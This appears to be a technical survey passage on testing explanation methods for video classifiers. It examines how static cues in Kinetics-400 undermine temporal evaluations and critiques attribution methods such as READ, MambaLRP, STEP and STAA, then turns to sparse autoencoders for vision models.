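An explanation of a video model can correctly highlight motion only if the model uses motion. Many Kinetics-400 clips can be recognised with hardly any motion, because a static cue (something visible in a single frame) is enough to identify the action. For example, one frame of someone with a trumpet at their lips is enough to recognise "playing trumpet". The more clips are like this, the less we can learn from a test on Kinetics-400 about how an explanation method handles time.

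A model can classify most Kinetics-400 clips correctly without knowing the order of their frames. A network design called TSN classifies a few frames of a clip separately and averages the results, so their order makes no difference. With a ResNet-50, it reached 69.5% accuracy, according to *Knowledge Integration Networks for Action Recognition* (2020). That figure comes from several frames per clip, so it isn't a single-frame accuracy. An early paper on the dataset, *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (2017), gives types of swimming as an example of classes that do need temporal reasoning.

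### Shuffled frames and human viewers

In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) tested which actions people need motion to recognise. They kept every frame of each clip but shuffled the order. Viewers still tend to see motion in a shuffled video, so the researchers showed the frames alternately on the left and right of the screen, with the other half black, to make the clip look like a slide show. Viewers then chose the action from a list of 5 to 15 similar ones. For a barbecue clip, the other options were also kinds of cooking.

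The study covered Kinetics-400 and Something-Something, whose classes describe simple actions with arbitrary objects. Each class had 15 to 30 clips. A class counted as temporal if viewers got more than 70% right with the frames in order and their accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points (60 for Something-Something) when the frames were shuffled. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues also added classes that viewers often chose by mistake. The resulting set, Temporal-50, has 32 classes from Kinetics-400 and 18 from Something-Something. For comparison, they made Static-50 from classes where shuffling barely affected accuracy.

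Ski jumping lost the most, 73 points, because viewers confused it with other kinds of skiing. Playing cards lost 67 points, mostly to shuffling cards. The 32 classes are 8% of Kinetics-400, but this share depends on the threshold, and motion may still help with a class that lost 35 points.

The boundary between Temporal-50 and Static-50 is also rough. The largest published drops are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each class had 15 clips, so one clip changes the result by almost 7 points. Sneezing lost 47 points, and viewers confused it with yawning and blowing one's nose. However, sneezing is not in Temporal-50, and the other two are in Static-50. One Something-Something class, "Lifting up one end of something, then letting it drop down", is in both sets.

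Sevilla-Lara and colleagues then compared the accuracy of several networks on the two sets. R2D, which processes frames one by one, was 1.1 points more accurate on the temporal classes than on the static ones. The gap was 4.2 points for R(2+1)D, which has convolutions over time, and 9.5 points when its input was optical flow, a map of how each pixel moves. The researchers take the growing gap as a sign that Temporal-50 measures how well a network handles time. But R2D has no access to motion and still did no worse on the temporal classes, so an action that people can't recognise from shuffled frames may still have static cues that a network can learn.

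### Static and dynamic information inside a network

Accuracy alone does not show what a network represents internally. Kowal, Siam and colleagues measured this with pairs of altered videos in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022). The videos in a static pair have the same frames in a different order. The videos in a dynamic pair have the same movement, but an image filter gives them different colours and textures. If a unit of the network responds similarly to both videos in static pairs but not in dynamic pairs, it mainly encodes static information.

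For each type of pair, the researchers compute the correlation $S$ between the network's responses to the two videos, averaged over the units in a layer. They convert the correlations into shares, with pairs of identical videos as a reference:

$$\text{share}_F = \frac{e^{S_F}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}} + e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}} + e^{1}}$$

where $F$ is static or dynamic, and the 1 is the correlation for identical videos. Kowal and colleagues describe the shares as percentages of units, but they are not direct counts. As long as the correlations lie between 0 and 1, no share can exceed 42%.

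Most of the networks trained on Kinetics-400 encoded mainly static information. Several CNNs with convolutions over time had about the same share of dynamic information as C2D, which has no such convolutions. In two transformers, the dynamic share rose until about halfway through the network and then levelled off or fell slightly. The main exception was SlowFast, which has a slow branch for a few widely spaced frames and a fast branch for many closely spaced ones. The fast branch encoded much more dynamic information and passed some of it to the slow branch.

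Kowal and colleagues also trained the two branches as separate networks, called SlowOnly and FastOnly, on different datasets. The shares below come from the extended version of the study, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022). The correlations are calculated from these shares using the formula above.

| Network | Training data | Static share | Dynamic share | Static correlation | Dynamic correlation |
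|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly | Kinetics-400 | 38.4% | 21.4% | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| SlowOnly | Something-Something V2 | 32.6% | 23.6% | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| FastOnly | Kinetics-400 | 30.9% | 27.3% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| FastOnly | Something-Something V2 | 23.0% | 28.5% | 0.25 | 0.47 |

A static correlation of 0.95 means that shuffling the frames hardly changed SlowOnly's last layer. Training on Something-Something lowered the static correlation of both networks but did little to raise the dynamic correlation, which fell for FastOnly. The dynamic shares therefore rose mostly because static information weakened. The first version of the study reported dynamic shares of 28.2% and 31.6% for Something-Something, so the revision also made the gap between the datasets much smaller.

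The comparison has two further weaknesses. The researchers tested each dataset's networks on a different set of videos. The filter also leaves outlines largely intact, so a dynamic pair still shares the shapes of objects, as Kowal and colleagues acknowledge.

In their other experiment, which is easier to interpret, they trained and tested the networks on shuffled frames. Accuracy fell much less on Kinetics-400 than on Something-Something. It also fell little on Diving48, a diving dataset meant to require motion. However, all the networks started from weights trained on Kinetics-400, which may have helped most on that dataset.

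### Clips with the people painted out

In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) fine-tuned TimeSformer, a video transformer, on the 32 Kinetics classes from Temporal-50, a set of classes that were supposed to need motion. It reached an accuracy of 80.9%. When they removed the people from the test clips and filled in the background, it still classified about 62% of the clips correctly (77.0% of its original accuracy), compared with about 3% for random guessing.

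The model kept only 23.4% of its accuracy when the researchers replaced the background with one colour and left the people in. This test may underestimate how much the people help the model recognise an action, since ordinary clips don't have single-colour backgrounds. The researchers also put people in front of the background from a clip of another class. The model then named the person's action in only 9.6% of cases, and in 36.3% of its errors it named the background clip's action.

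Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the test on UCF101, an older action dataset, with 13 "temporal" classes that people find hard to recognise without several frames and 13 that they recognise even from shuffled frames. With the people removed, the model kept 79.4% of its accuracy on the first group and 65.8% on the second, so it depended on the background at least as much for the temporal classes. The results show that the model could do without a visible person, but it may still have used motion, because equipment and camera movement can remain in the background clips and the filled area may reveal where the person was.

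### TRoVe

*TROVE* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRoVe, a method that searches a trained model for static cues that cause errors. It works on vision-language models, which classify a clip by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. In one example, VideoCLIP-XL tends to label clips of "swinging on something" as "climbing tree" when trees are visible.

To find such cues, TRoVe turns every frame of a labelled set of clips into a still video by repeating it. It then groups the frames that the model represents similarly. One group might consist of frames with trees. For each group $C$ and class $y$, TRoVe computes two scores. The error contribution score is the accuracy on clips of the class without a frame from the group, minus the accuracy on clips with one:

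$$ECS_C^y = acc_{\neg C}^y - acc_C^y$$

The static bias score uses the frames in the group that come from misclassified clips of class $y$. It is the average probability that the model gives to the same wrong answer $\hat{y}$ when it sees only one of these frames, repeated:

$$SBS_C^y = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{I \in C_{\text{wrong}}} p_{\hat{y}}(I, I, \dots, I)$$

TRoVe ranks the groups by the sum of the two scores. For example, if accuracy on "swinging on something" were 0.70 without trees and 0.50 with them, and the model gave "climbing tree" an average probability of 0.40 from still frames, the sum would be $0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60$. The real figures are similar. Varma and colleagues used an object detector to find the trees, and VideoCLIP-XL's accuracy on the class was 16.7 points lower when they were present. On still frames with trees from misclassified clips, its highest class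 probability averaged 42.8%. This average was only about 3 points lower for frames without trees, so the model was confident about still frames in general, and the evidence that trees in particular mislead it comes mainly from the drop in accuracy.

### The test with planted cues

Varma and colleagues checked TRoVe against known answers by training models on short sequences of a blue circle moving north, south, east or west. They planted a static cue that appeared mostly when the circle moved south: a red background, a red square, or a red circle instead of a blue one. They kept 101 models that had clearly learned the shortcut and made errors because of it. A good method should rank the frames with the planted cue first.

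Averaged over the 101 models, about 99% of TRoVe's top 25 frames contained the cue, compared with about 77% for the nearest alternative, which ranks frames by the model's confidence in them. This is a relative gain of 28.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from the coloured backgrounds and circles. For the red square, both methods scored between 97% and 98%.

The test shows that TRoVe can find a strong cue in a simple scene. Real clips contain many cues, and the researchers discarded models with a weak bias, so TRoVe's success rate on Kinetics-400 could be much lower.

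### The Kinetics-400 classes it flags

TRoVe found between 36 and 116 static biases in each of six video models on Kinetics-400, with a mean of 84.5. The mean was 134.5 for four image models, which average their results over the frames. However, the ranges overlap, since one version of the image model CLIP had only 92.

All six video models had biases that affected "sneezing" and "cracking neck". Biases affected 33 classes in both ViCLIP-B and ViCLIP-L, which are related models. One of these classes was "sticking tongue out", where a visible baby led to answers such as "baby waking up". Four of the 33 are in Temporal-50 and four are in Static-50. TRoVe found no such bias in any of the six models for 185 classes, including "training dog" and "dancing ballet".

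TRoVe looks only for cues that cause errors, so its results don't show that the models recognise those 185 classes by motion. It would not flag a model that recognises ballet by the costume and is usually right. Some of the errors it does flag may not be errors. ViCLIP-L labelled somersaults into a pool as "springboard diving", which Varma and colleagues note may be correct.

Varma and colleagues also used the results to correct the models. When a test clip contained a frame from a flagged group, they replaced the standard text descriptions of the classes with ones trained on clips from that group. The table shows how often the model's top five answers included the correct class for test clips with one of the 20 highest-ranked cues.

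| Model | Affected classes, before | Affected classes, after | All clips with a cue, before | All clips with a cue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCLIP-XL | 51.7% | 94.4% | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| ViCLIP-B | 45.3% | 95.8% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| ViCLIP-L | 71.4% | 96.9% | 77.1% | 80.7% |

ViCLIP-B's relative gain on the affected classes is 111%, but each figure for these classes comes from fewer than 100 clips. When only the top answer counts, VideoCLIP-XL's accuracy rose from 18.0% to 61.8% on the affected classes and fell from about 61% to 56% on the other clips with a cue. Part of the gain may come from the new descriptions making the model more likely to guess the affected classes for any clip.

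TRoVe found only 14 biases on Something-Something, and Varma and colleagues attribute VideoCLIP-XL's poor accuracy there to general limitations, not static cues. The correction still raised the top-five figure for the affected classes from 7.3% to 97.6%, so a large gain from the correction is weak evidence that a static cue caused the errors.

### Consequences for testing explanations

A heatmap that highlights the background, such as the tennis court in Saha and colleagues' example, may be faithful. The experiments with painted-out people make this plausible even for classes such as ski jumping. They don't show that any particular background heatmap is faithful, because a model can use the background in one clip and the movement in the next.

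Static cues also let a method that ignores time score well. Suppose a tennis clip has four frames, and the model gives "playing tennis" a probability of 0.85 from any one frame, 0.88 from any two, 0.89 from any three and 0.90 from all four. An insertion test that restores the frames one at a time and averages the four probabilities gives 0.88 for every order, so a random ranking of the frames does as well as a perfect one. Suppose that for another clip the probability is 0.90 when the model has both the first and last frames, and 0.10 otherwise. The best order then scores 0.70 and the worst 0.30, so this clip, unlike the first, can be used to test whether a method finds the right moments.

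Researchers could improve the test by using only the Kinetics-400 classes that seem to need motion. The 32 Kinetics-400 classes in Temporal-50 have about 1,600 validation clips, more than many tests of explanations use. But the result for TimeSformer suggests that choosing classes isn't enough, because a model may still recognise many of the clips from the background.

It might be better to choose clips using the model under test. Researchers could shuffle a clip's frames, or repeat a single frame, and keep the clip if the model's prediction changes. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues avoided choosing classes with a model because they wanted a benchmark that did not depend on any one network. That dependence is an advantage when testing explanations, because an explanation is meant to show what a particular network used.

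Even clips chosen this way may be recognisable with very little motion. In *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, Wijayasingha (2026) looks for small sets of frames that preserve a model's prediction when copies of them replace all the other frames. For a Something-Something clip of "Approaching something with your camera", two frames were enough, one with the object far away and one with it close up. An explanation method could score well on such a clip by finding two informative frames, without showing how anything moved between them.

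## Tests of explanations for video models

Attribution methods for video have to score time as well as space. VideoMamba divides a clip of 16 frames into 3,136 patches, 196 per frame, and a full explanation gives each patch a score. The frames can then be ranked by their average patch score. The highest-ranked frame may not contain the highest-scoring patches. For example, if four patches on the racket score 10 in one frame of a tennis clip and the rest score 0, that frame's average is 40/196 ≈ 0.20, so it ranks below a frame in which every patch scores 0.3.

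Neighbouring frames look alike, which makes it hard to measure what one frame contributes. If a racket hits a ball in frame 8, frames 7 and 9 show nearly the same scene, so hiding frame 8 alone may barely change the prediction. Hiding several consecutive frames together avoids this, but then they all share one score. Some methods let the hidden region follow an object through the clip. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) point out in *REVEX* that such a region gives every frame the same relevance, because it spans the whole clip, and that it misses objects that enter later.

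### Blurring, blanking or repeating a frame

In a removal test on video, replacing a frame with a blank one removes everything in it, but also makes the clip flash in a way unlike anything in the network's training data. When Gaya-Morey and colleagues filled regions with a solid colour such as black, the networks could no longer identify the class, whichever region they hid, so they used blur instead. Blur keeps the colours and the rough layout, and a blurred tennis player still runs across the court, so it probably removes detail more thoroughly than motion.

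Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, replace a hidden frame with a copy of the nearest visible one, which keeps the scene but stops the movement. They reject shuffling the frames because it creates false movements, and blending them because it leaves ghost images. They claim that copying reduces motion to exactly zero, which is true within a run of copies, but the picture still jumps from one visible frame to the next. For example, if one visible frame shows a plate in the hand and the next shows it on the table, the two frames still show the plate before and after it moved.

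With state-space models, the tester can also leave the hidden patches out of the sequence. Trędowicz and colleagues tested READ both this way and with a colour fill. They describe the fill as the average colour of the dataset in the main text but as the average of the clip in the appendix, a discrepancy that matters for reproducing the scores.

### Image methods adapted to video

STEP (spatio-temporal extremal perturbation) searches for a mask that keeps the class probability high while blurring all but a set share of the video. In *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) added a penalty that keeps the mask smooth over both time and space. They compared STEP with image methods on two kinds of video network and three datasets. Two of the datasets were nine and five times as large as the samples in their earlier study.

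They also found that insertion and deletion tests gave inconsistent results. They attribute this to deletion, which tends to produce adversarial inputs, meaning altered videos that disrupt the network's predictions for reasons unrelated to their content. They therefore devised a check of each test's reliability, to be applied before using the test to rank methods.

REVEX adapts six removal methods to video, including LIME, RISE, Kernel SHAP and Occlusion. Gaya-Morey and colleagues compared them with four existing methods, including Grad-CAM, on three networks. They used 30 videos each from Kinetics-400, UCF101 and ETRI-Activity3D (daily activities filmed at home), keeping only videos that all three networks classified correctly. They count 2,700 explanations, but there can be at most 2,520 because two of the ten methods do not run on one of the networks.

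The video version of LIME did best on deletion and insertion, with deletion scores up to 31% lower and insertion scores up to 30% higher than those of other methods. RISE did best on average drop, which is how far the prediction falls when parts of the video are blurred, with lower-scoring parts blurred more. This measure may favour the smooth, broad maps that RISE produces, because a heatmap with high scores nearly everywhere would leave the video almost unblurred.

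These tests give little information about how well the methods identify the important moments in Kinetics-400 videos. RISE's grid had only four divisions in time, so each covers about 20 frames on a network that takes 80. The deletion and insertion tests also used the same kind of blur as the six adapted methods, which may have given those methods an advantage over the four existing ones.

STAA (Wang and Liu, 2024) explains a video transformer's predictions using the attention weights in its last layer. Wang and Liu tested it on TimeSformer with 12,000 Kinetics-400 videos, 30 from each class. Their enhanced version sets a score to zero unless it is at least one standard deviation above the frame's average. They compared STAA with a version of SHAP that scores eight segments of the clip and a version of LIME that scores regions within single frames.

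Their measure of faithfulness hides the 70% of regions that an explanation ranks highest:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|f(x_i) - f(x_i \setminus s_i)\right|$$

where $f$ is the rescaled prediction and $x_i \setminus s_i$ is the video without those regions. By this formula, a score close to 1 means that hiding the regions changed almost nothing. Wang and Liu interpret it the other way round, as a sign that the regions were crucial. The third column of the table gives the change in the prediction that the formula implies.

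| Method | Reported faithfulness | Implied change in prediction | Monotonicity | Seconds per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAA, enhanced | 0.844 | 0.156 | 0.850 | 0.16 |
| SHAP | 0.769 | 0.231 | −0.535 | 5.59 |
| LIME | 0.525 | 0.475 | −0.411 | 46.83 |
| STAA, raw attention | 0.190 | 0.810 | 0.496 | 0.16 |

If the code follows the formula, the enhanced version is the least faithful of the four and the raw attention weights are the most faithful. If it follows the text, the order reverses. Monotonicity measures whether the prediction falls further as the test hides more of the video. This will often happen with a random ranking too, so a high value is weak evidence.

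The comparison with LIME is also flawed, because Wang and Liu ran LIME on a separate image transformer that classifies single frames, not on the network that STAA explained. These problems don't affect STAA's speed advantage over SHAP, but the claim that STAA is more faithful needs a new test.

### How READ divides up a model's memory

READ works from the memory that VideoMamba updates with each patch. Each of the model's blocks scans the sequence forwards and backwards. The class token stands at the start of the sequence, so the forward scan reaches it before any patch. Only in the backward scan, where it comes last, does it receive information from the whole clip. At each step $s$ of that scan, the memory $h$ changes as follows:

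$$h_s = a_s \odot h_{s-1} + b_s\,u_s$$

Here $u_s$ is the content of the current patch, $b_s$ sets how much of it enters the memory, and $a_s$ sets how much of the old memory survives. Both $a_s$ and $b_s$ depend on the clip, but for any one clip they are fixed numbers. The final memory is therefore a sum with one term per patch:

$$h_{\text{final}} = \sum_s \Big(\prod_{r>s} a_r\Big)\, b_s\,u_s$$

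For example, suppose three patches add 4, 2 and 1 to the memory, and half of the memory survives each step. The memory is 4 after the first patch, $2+2=4$ after the second and $2+1=3$ after the third. The first patch contributes $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ to the final value, the second $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ and the third 1.

Trędowicz and colleagues turn these terms into a heatmap in four steps:

1. Convert each patch's term into an effect on the class score. VideoMamba rescales its final vector to a fixed length before it computes the scores, so a patch that only lengthens the vector should get no credit. READ uses the gradient of the class score, averaged over the change that each block makes to the vector.
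2. Correct the position. Before each scan, a small convolution mixes neighbouring patches, so READ passes the credit back in proportion to the convolution's weights.
3. Keep only the 96 strongest channels in each block, and lower the score of any patch whose contributions largely cancel one another.
4. To score a frame, average its patches and divide by the square root of the amount that any content in that position could have added to the memory.

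The division is exact within a block but approximate across blocks, because READ does not account for how later blocks transform the output of earlier ones.

Trędowicz and colleagues ran one clip through the model while holding some internal values at those from a second clip. Holding the gates, which scale each block's output, made the model predict the second clip's class in 92% of 40 Kinetics-400 pairs, while holding the values that control the memory never did. They take this as support for READ, because its calculation includes the gates. But the result also suggests a weakness in READ's approximation, which treats the gates as given and so leaves out any effect a patch has on the prediction by changing a later gate.

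### Results on three video datasets

Trędowicz and colleagues compared READ with Integrated Gradients, MambaLRP and Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. They added two controls that use neither the model nor the class: one assigns random scores, and the other always highlights the centre of the picture. The table gives insertion minus deletion for the middle-sized model, VideoMamba-S. In the first three columns, the test hides whole frames, and in the last three it hides patches within each frame. SSv2 stands for Something-Something V2.

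| Method | Frames: SSv2 | Frames: Kinetics-400 | Frames: COIN | Patches: SSv2 | Patches: Kinetics-400 | Patches: COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.564 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.467 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.241 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.250 |
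| Centre | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.003 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| Random | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |

Random scores come out slightly below zero because the test restores or removes between 1/16 and 14/16 of the clip. On average, this leaves 1/16 more of the clip visible in the deletion half than in the insertion half.

The methods' ranking for frames depends on the dataset. READ narrowly leads MambaLRP on Kinetics-400 but trails it on Something-Something V2, and Layer-CAM and Integrated Gradients also swap places. The rank correlation between the two datasets is 0.6, but with only four methods, a random order would give a correlation at least that high about one time in five. Kinetics-400 and COIN give the same order for frames. For patches within frames, Kinetics-400 and Something-Something V2 also give the same order, so these two datasets differ only in their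 rankings for frames. The firmer result is that MambaLRP and READ beat the other two methods in every column.

READ's lead of 0.005 on Kinetics-400 is fragile. READ trails MambaLRP there on the smallest VideoMamba model, and without post-processing it scores 0.128 on VideoMamba-S, which would put it behind MambaLRP on that model too. On Something-Something V2, READ does better without post-processing, at 0.174, but still not as well as MambaLRP. The scores in the tuning experiments match those in the main comparison, so the researchers probably tuned READ on the same 2,000 clips per dataset that they tested it on. They kept one setting for all the datasets, even where other settings scored higher, which limits the advantage this could give.

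Another test measured how accurately the model classified a clip when it could see only a method's top-ranked frames. Frames chosen by attribution scores gave better accuracy than evenly spaced ones. For the smallest and largest models, however, the differences between READ and MambaLRP on Kinetics-400 were small compared with the noise.

The paper's text differs from its tables in two places. The text describes Kinetics-400 as the dataset where READ's advantage on frames is largest, but READ's lead on COIN is 0.045, nine times its lead on Kinetics-400. The text also gives the times for the largest model as 88 ms for READ, 125 ms for Layer-CAM and 0.99 seconds for Integrated Gradients. The cost table lists those times under VideoMamba-S and gives 162 ms, 231 ms and 2.05 seconds for the largest model. The methods rank in the same order of speed in both sets of times.

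All the methods passed a check with random weights. READ and MambaLRP also produced nearly unrelated heatmaps for the predicted class and a randomly chosen class. Layer-CAM's heatmaps for the two classes had a correlation of at least 0.70 for every dataset and model size, so they depend rather little on the class being explained.

### Preference for the first frame

For VideoMamba-S on 300 Kinetics-400 clips, Trędowicz and colleagues found that the methods gave the first of 16 frames the highest score much more often than the rate of about 6.2% expected by chance. For their COIN clips, which have 32 frames, the chance rate is 3.1%.

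| Method | Kinetics-400 | SSv2 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | 86.7% | 89.3% | 71.7% |
| MambaLRP | 67.0% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| READ | 28.0% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.7% | 10.7% | 9.0% |
| Chance | 6.2% | 6.2% | 3.1% |

READ is close to chance on two of the datasets but not on Kinetics-400, where Integrated Gradients has a weaker preference on both VideoMamba-S and the largest model.

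The bias towards the first frame probably comes from the backward scan. This scan reaches the first frame last, just before the class token, so that frame's content has faded least from the memory. A method that mainly measures how much content reaches the memory will therefore favour the first frame whatever it shows. READ gives positive or negative scores and divides out part of the position effect.

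To test this, the researchers computed the correlation between a frame's score and its position in 40 clips of pure noise. On the Something-Something V2 model, the correlation was −0.72 for MambaLRP and 0.07 for READ, so MambaLRP's scores tended to fall from the first frame on. On the Kinetics-400 model, it was −0.51 for MambaLRP and −0.29 for READ.

Trędowicz and colleagues treat the preference for early frames as a bias of the explanation methods. But if early frames fade least from the model's memory, the model may rely on them more, and a faithful heatmap should show that. Noise clips can't show whether the preference comes from the model or the explanation method, because they pass through the same fading memory. On Kinetics-400, where one frame is often enough to recognise the action, a model could rely on the first frame without losing much accuracy. Hiding each frame in turn and comparing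 how much the class score falls at each position would show how much of the preference comes from the model.

COIN's step markings give an independent check. The marked step covered half of the sampled frames on average, so a randomly chosen frame should fall inside it about 50% of the time. READ's top frame fell inside the marked step in 53% to 59% of 300 clips, depending on model size, and MambaLRP's in 47% to 50%. On VideoMamba-S, READ's 53.3% is only about one standard error above chance.

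Layer-CAM scored only 17.7% on the same model, and its preference for the first frame may explain nearly all of this low score. The centre control's top frame lay inside the step in 7.3% of clips, and that frame is presumably the first one, because the control gives every frame the same score. A method that chose the first frame in 71.7% of clips and a random frame in the rest would be right about $0.717 \times 0.073 + 0.283 \times 0.5 = 19\%$ of the time.

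### Separate masks for where and when

A single map cannot show whether a frame scores highly for its objects or for its movement. Vasu and colleagues therefore compute two masks for each clip. The appearance mask $M_a$ marks pixels in every frame, and the motion mask $M_m$ marks whole frames. They blur the pixels outside the appearance mask,

$$x^{\text{app}} = M_a \odot x + (1 - M_a)\odot \text{blur}(x)$$

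and then replace every frame outside the motion mask with a copy of the nearest frame inside it.

Both masks start out vague, and 500 rounds of optimisation sharpen them. The optimisation rewards a high probability for the model's original prediction and penalises masks that exceed a size limit. STEP's penalty also applies to masks below the limit, which forces them to the full size. A further penalty, the average of $M_a(1-M_m)$, applies when the appearance mask marks pixels in frames that the motion mask discards. In a clip that the model classified as "pour water", the motion mask kept two of eight frames, both showing a hand working a tap above a pot.

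The method works best with networks that predict a verb and a noun separately, such as "put down" and "plate". The test also sweeps the two masks separately. One sweep blurs or restores pixels and tracks the noun, and the other freezes or unfreezes frames and tracks the verb. Vasu and colleagues used 9,385 clips from EPIC-Kitchens-55 and 400 from EGTEA Gaze+, two collections of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint. They also used 200 clips from Something-Something V2, where each clip has one label, so both sweeps track the same class.

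The table compares the method with a version of STEP with an added motion mask. The network is TSM, a CNN that shifts some of its features between neighbouring frames.

| Dataset | Method | Pixels kept | Frames kept | Deletion: pixels | Deletion: frames | Insertion: pixels | Insertion: frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Two masks | 10.3% | 24.5% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
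| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | STEP | 70.2% | 89.8% | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Two masks | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | STEP | 60.6% | 81.8% | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| SSv2 | Two masks | 22.8% | 22.1% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| SSv2 | STEP | 79.3% | 86.7% | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The two-mask method beats the other methods on every deletion test in the table but on none of the insertion tests. Vasu and colleagues argue that insertion favours large masks. They tested this with artificial masks in which 90% of the marked positions came from a gradient ranking and the rest were random. Enlarging these masks from 5% to 60% of the video raised the insertion score from 0.314 to 0.505 but lowered the deletion score only from 0.242 to 0.218. They therefore treat deletion as the main measure.

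Li and colleagues distrust the deletion half of the test, and Vasu and colleagues' results give a further reason for caution. When Vasu and colleagues made the penalty on discarded frames very weak, the frame deletion score on Something-Something V2 fell to an excellent 0.026, but only because the motion mask had collapsed. The insertion score was 0.042. They conclude that a low deletion score alone is not evidence of a good explanation.

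The large lead in frame deletion may also partly result from the test's design. The frame sweep starts from the clip with the appearance mask already applied, and the extra penalty pushes that mask towards zero on discarded frames. After the sweep has frozen the important frames, the frames left to copy are mostly blurred. The verb's probability can then fall because the objects have disappeared, whether or not the motion mattered. When the researchers added the components of their method one at a time on EGTEA Gaze+, this penalty cut the frame deletion score from 0.48 to 0.08.

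The masks separate appearance from motion less well than their names suggest. In the median clip, the noun's influence on the motion mask was 1.23 times the verb's. For networks with a single output, the method has no verb to track, so it also rewards a motion mask that resembles the amount of movement in each frame.

Performance was worst on Something-Something V2, where motion matters most. Showing TSM only the selected frames preserved its prediction in 13% of clips. In a separate check on 50 clips, the figure was 46.5%, but the mask kept 67% of the frames instead of 22%. The paper does not explain the difference.

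The motion mask can still suggest where to look for static cues. For five EGTEA Gaze+ clips that TSM labelled "wash", the mask kept 0.8 frames out of eight on average, while the model remained about 90% confident. Vasu and colleagues suspect that the model recognises washing from the sink and running water, and propose freezing the clip to test this.

Vasu and colleagues did not test the method on Kinetics-400. Models trained on that dataset usually predict a single label, so they would need the version with the movement term, which performed worst. The method also uses only eight frames, and the researchers consider it unsuitable for longer interactions.

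### Claims about time on Kinetics-400

A good frame-ranking score on Kinetics-400 is evidence that a method finds frames that affect a particular network's prediction more than random frames do. On VideoMamba-S, for example, READ scores 0.144, compared with −0.024 when frames are scored at random. The score does not show that the method detects motion, because hiding a frame removes its objects and scenery along with its movement, and those static cues are often enough to recognise a Kinetics-400 action. It is also a poor basis for choosing between READ and MambaLRP for motion-dependent video, since their order reverses on Something-Something V2. Testing whether the highlighted frames contain the action requires a dataset with marked steps, such as COIN.

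A combined score for space and time provides even less information about time. When the Kinetics-400 test ranked all the patches in a clip together, MambaLRP scored 0.547, hardly more than its 0.536 for ranking patches within frames. The order of the four methods was also the same, with MambaLRP ahead of READ and Layer-CAM ahead of Integrated Gradients. Both pairs swap places when the test ranks frames, but the combined score does not show this.

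Running the frame test twice on the same clips, once with blank frames and once with copies of the nearest visible frame, would make Kinetics-400 more useful for testing explanations. Suppose blanking a method's top frames lowers the probability of "playing tennis" by 0.50, but replacing them with copies lowers it by only 0.05. The model then needed little from those frames that was missing from the neighbouring frames. If the copies lower it by 0.40, the top frames contained something their neighbours lacked, perhaps motion or a brief view of an object.

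## Tests of learned concepts and internal features

Concept methods such as TCAV and CRAFT are used to identify what a model represents, not only where in the image the evidence lies. Tests based on object boxes and pixel removal don't apply directly to concepts, so researchers have developed other scores. Some of these barely distinguish a trained method from an untrained one.

### Sparse autoencoders

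A single unit in a vision transformer often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to replace such units with features that each stand for one thing, only a few of them active at once. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, take the list of numbers $x$ that a transformer computes for one image patch, encode it as features $f$ and decode it again:

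$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The tables $W$ and the constants $b$ are learned by minimising

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total activity, which pushes most features to zero. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations. Stevens and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP represents each image patch with 768 numbers, and their SAE has 24,576 features.

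This loss does not take a feature's meaning into account. Suppose a patch's activity is $(6, 8)$. A "stripes" feature with direction $(1, 0)$ and a "hooves" feature with direction $(0, 1)$ reproduce it exactly with activations of 6 and 8, a total of 14. A single "zebra" feature with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ also reproduces it exactly, with an activation of 10. The loss is lower for the zebra feature because its total activation is smaller, even if the model itself handles stripes and hooves separately.

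SAEs for images are also less sparse than those for text. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released more than 80 SAEs for CLIP and DINO, an image model trained without captions. In one version of CLIP, about 500 or more features were active per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in the language model GPT-2 Small. When the number was limited to 64 or 128, some features still responded to several unrelated things. In some layers, replacing the model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction lowered the model's loss. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise. If so, the reconstruction is a less exact record of what the model computes.

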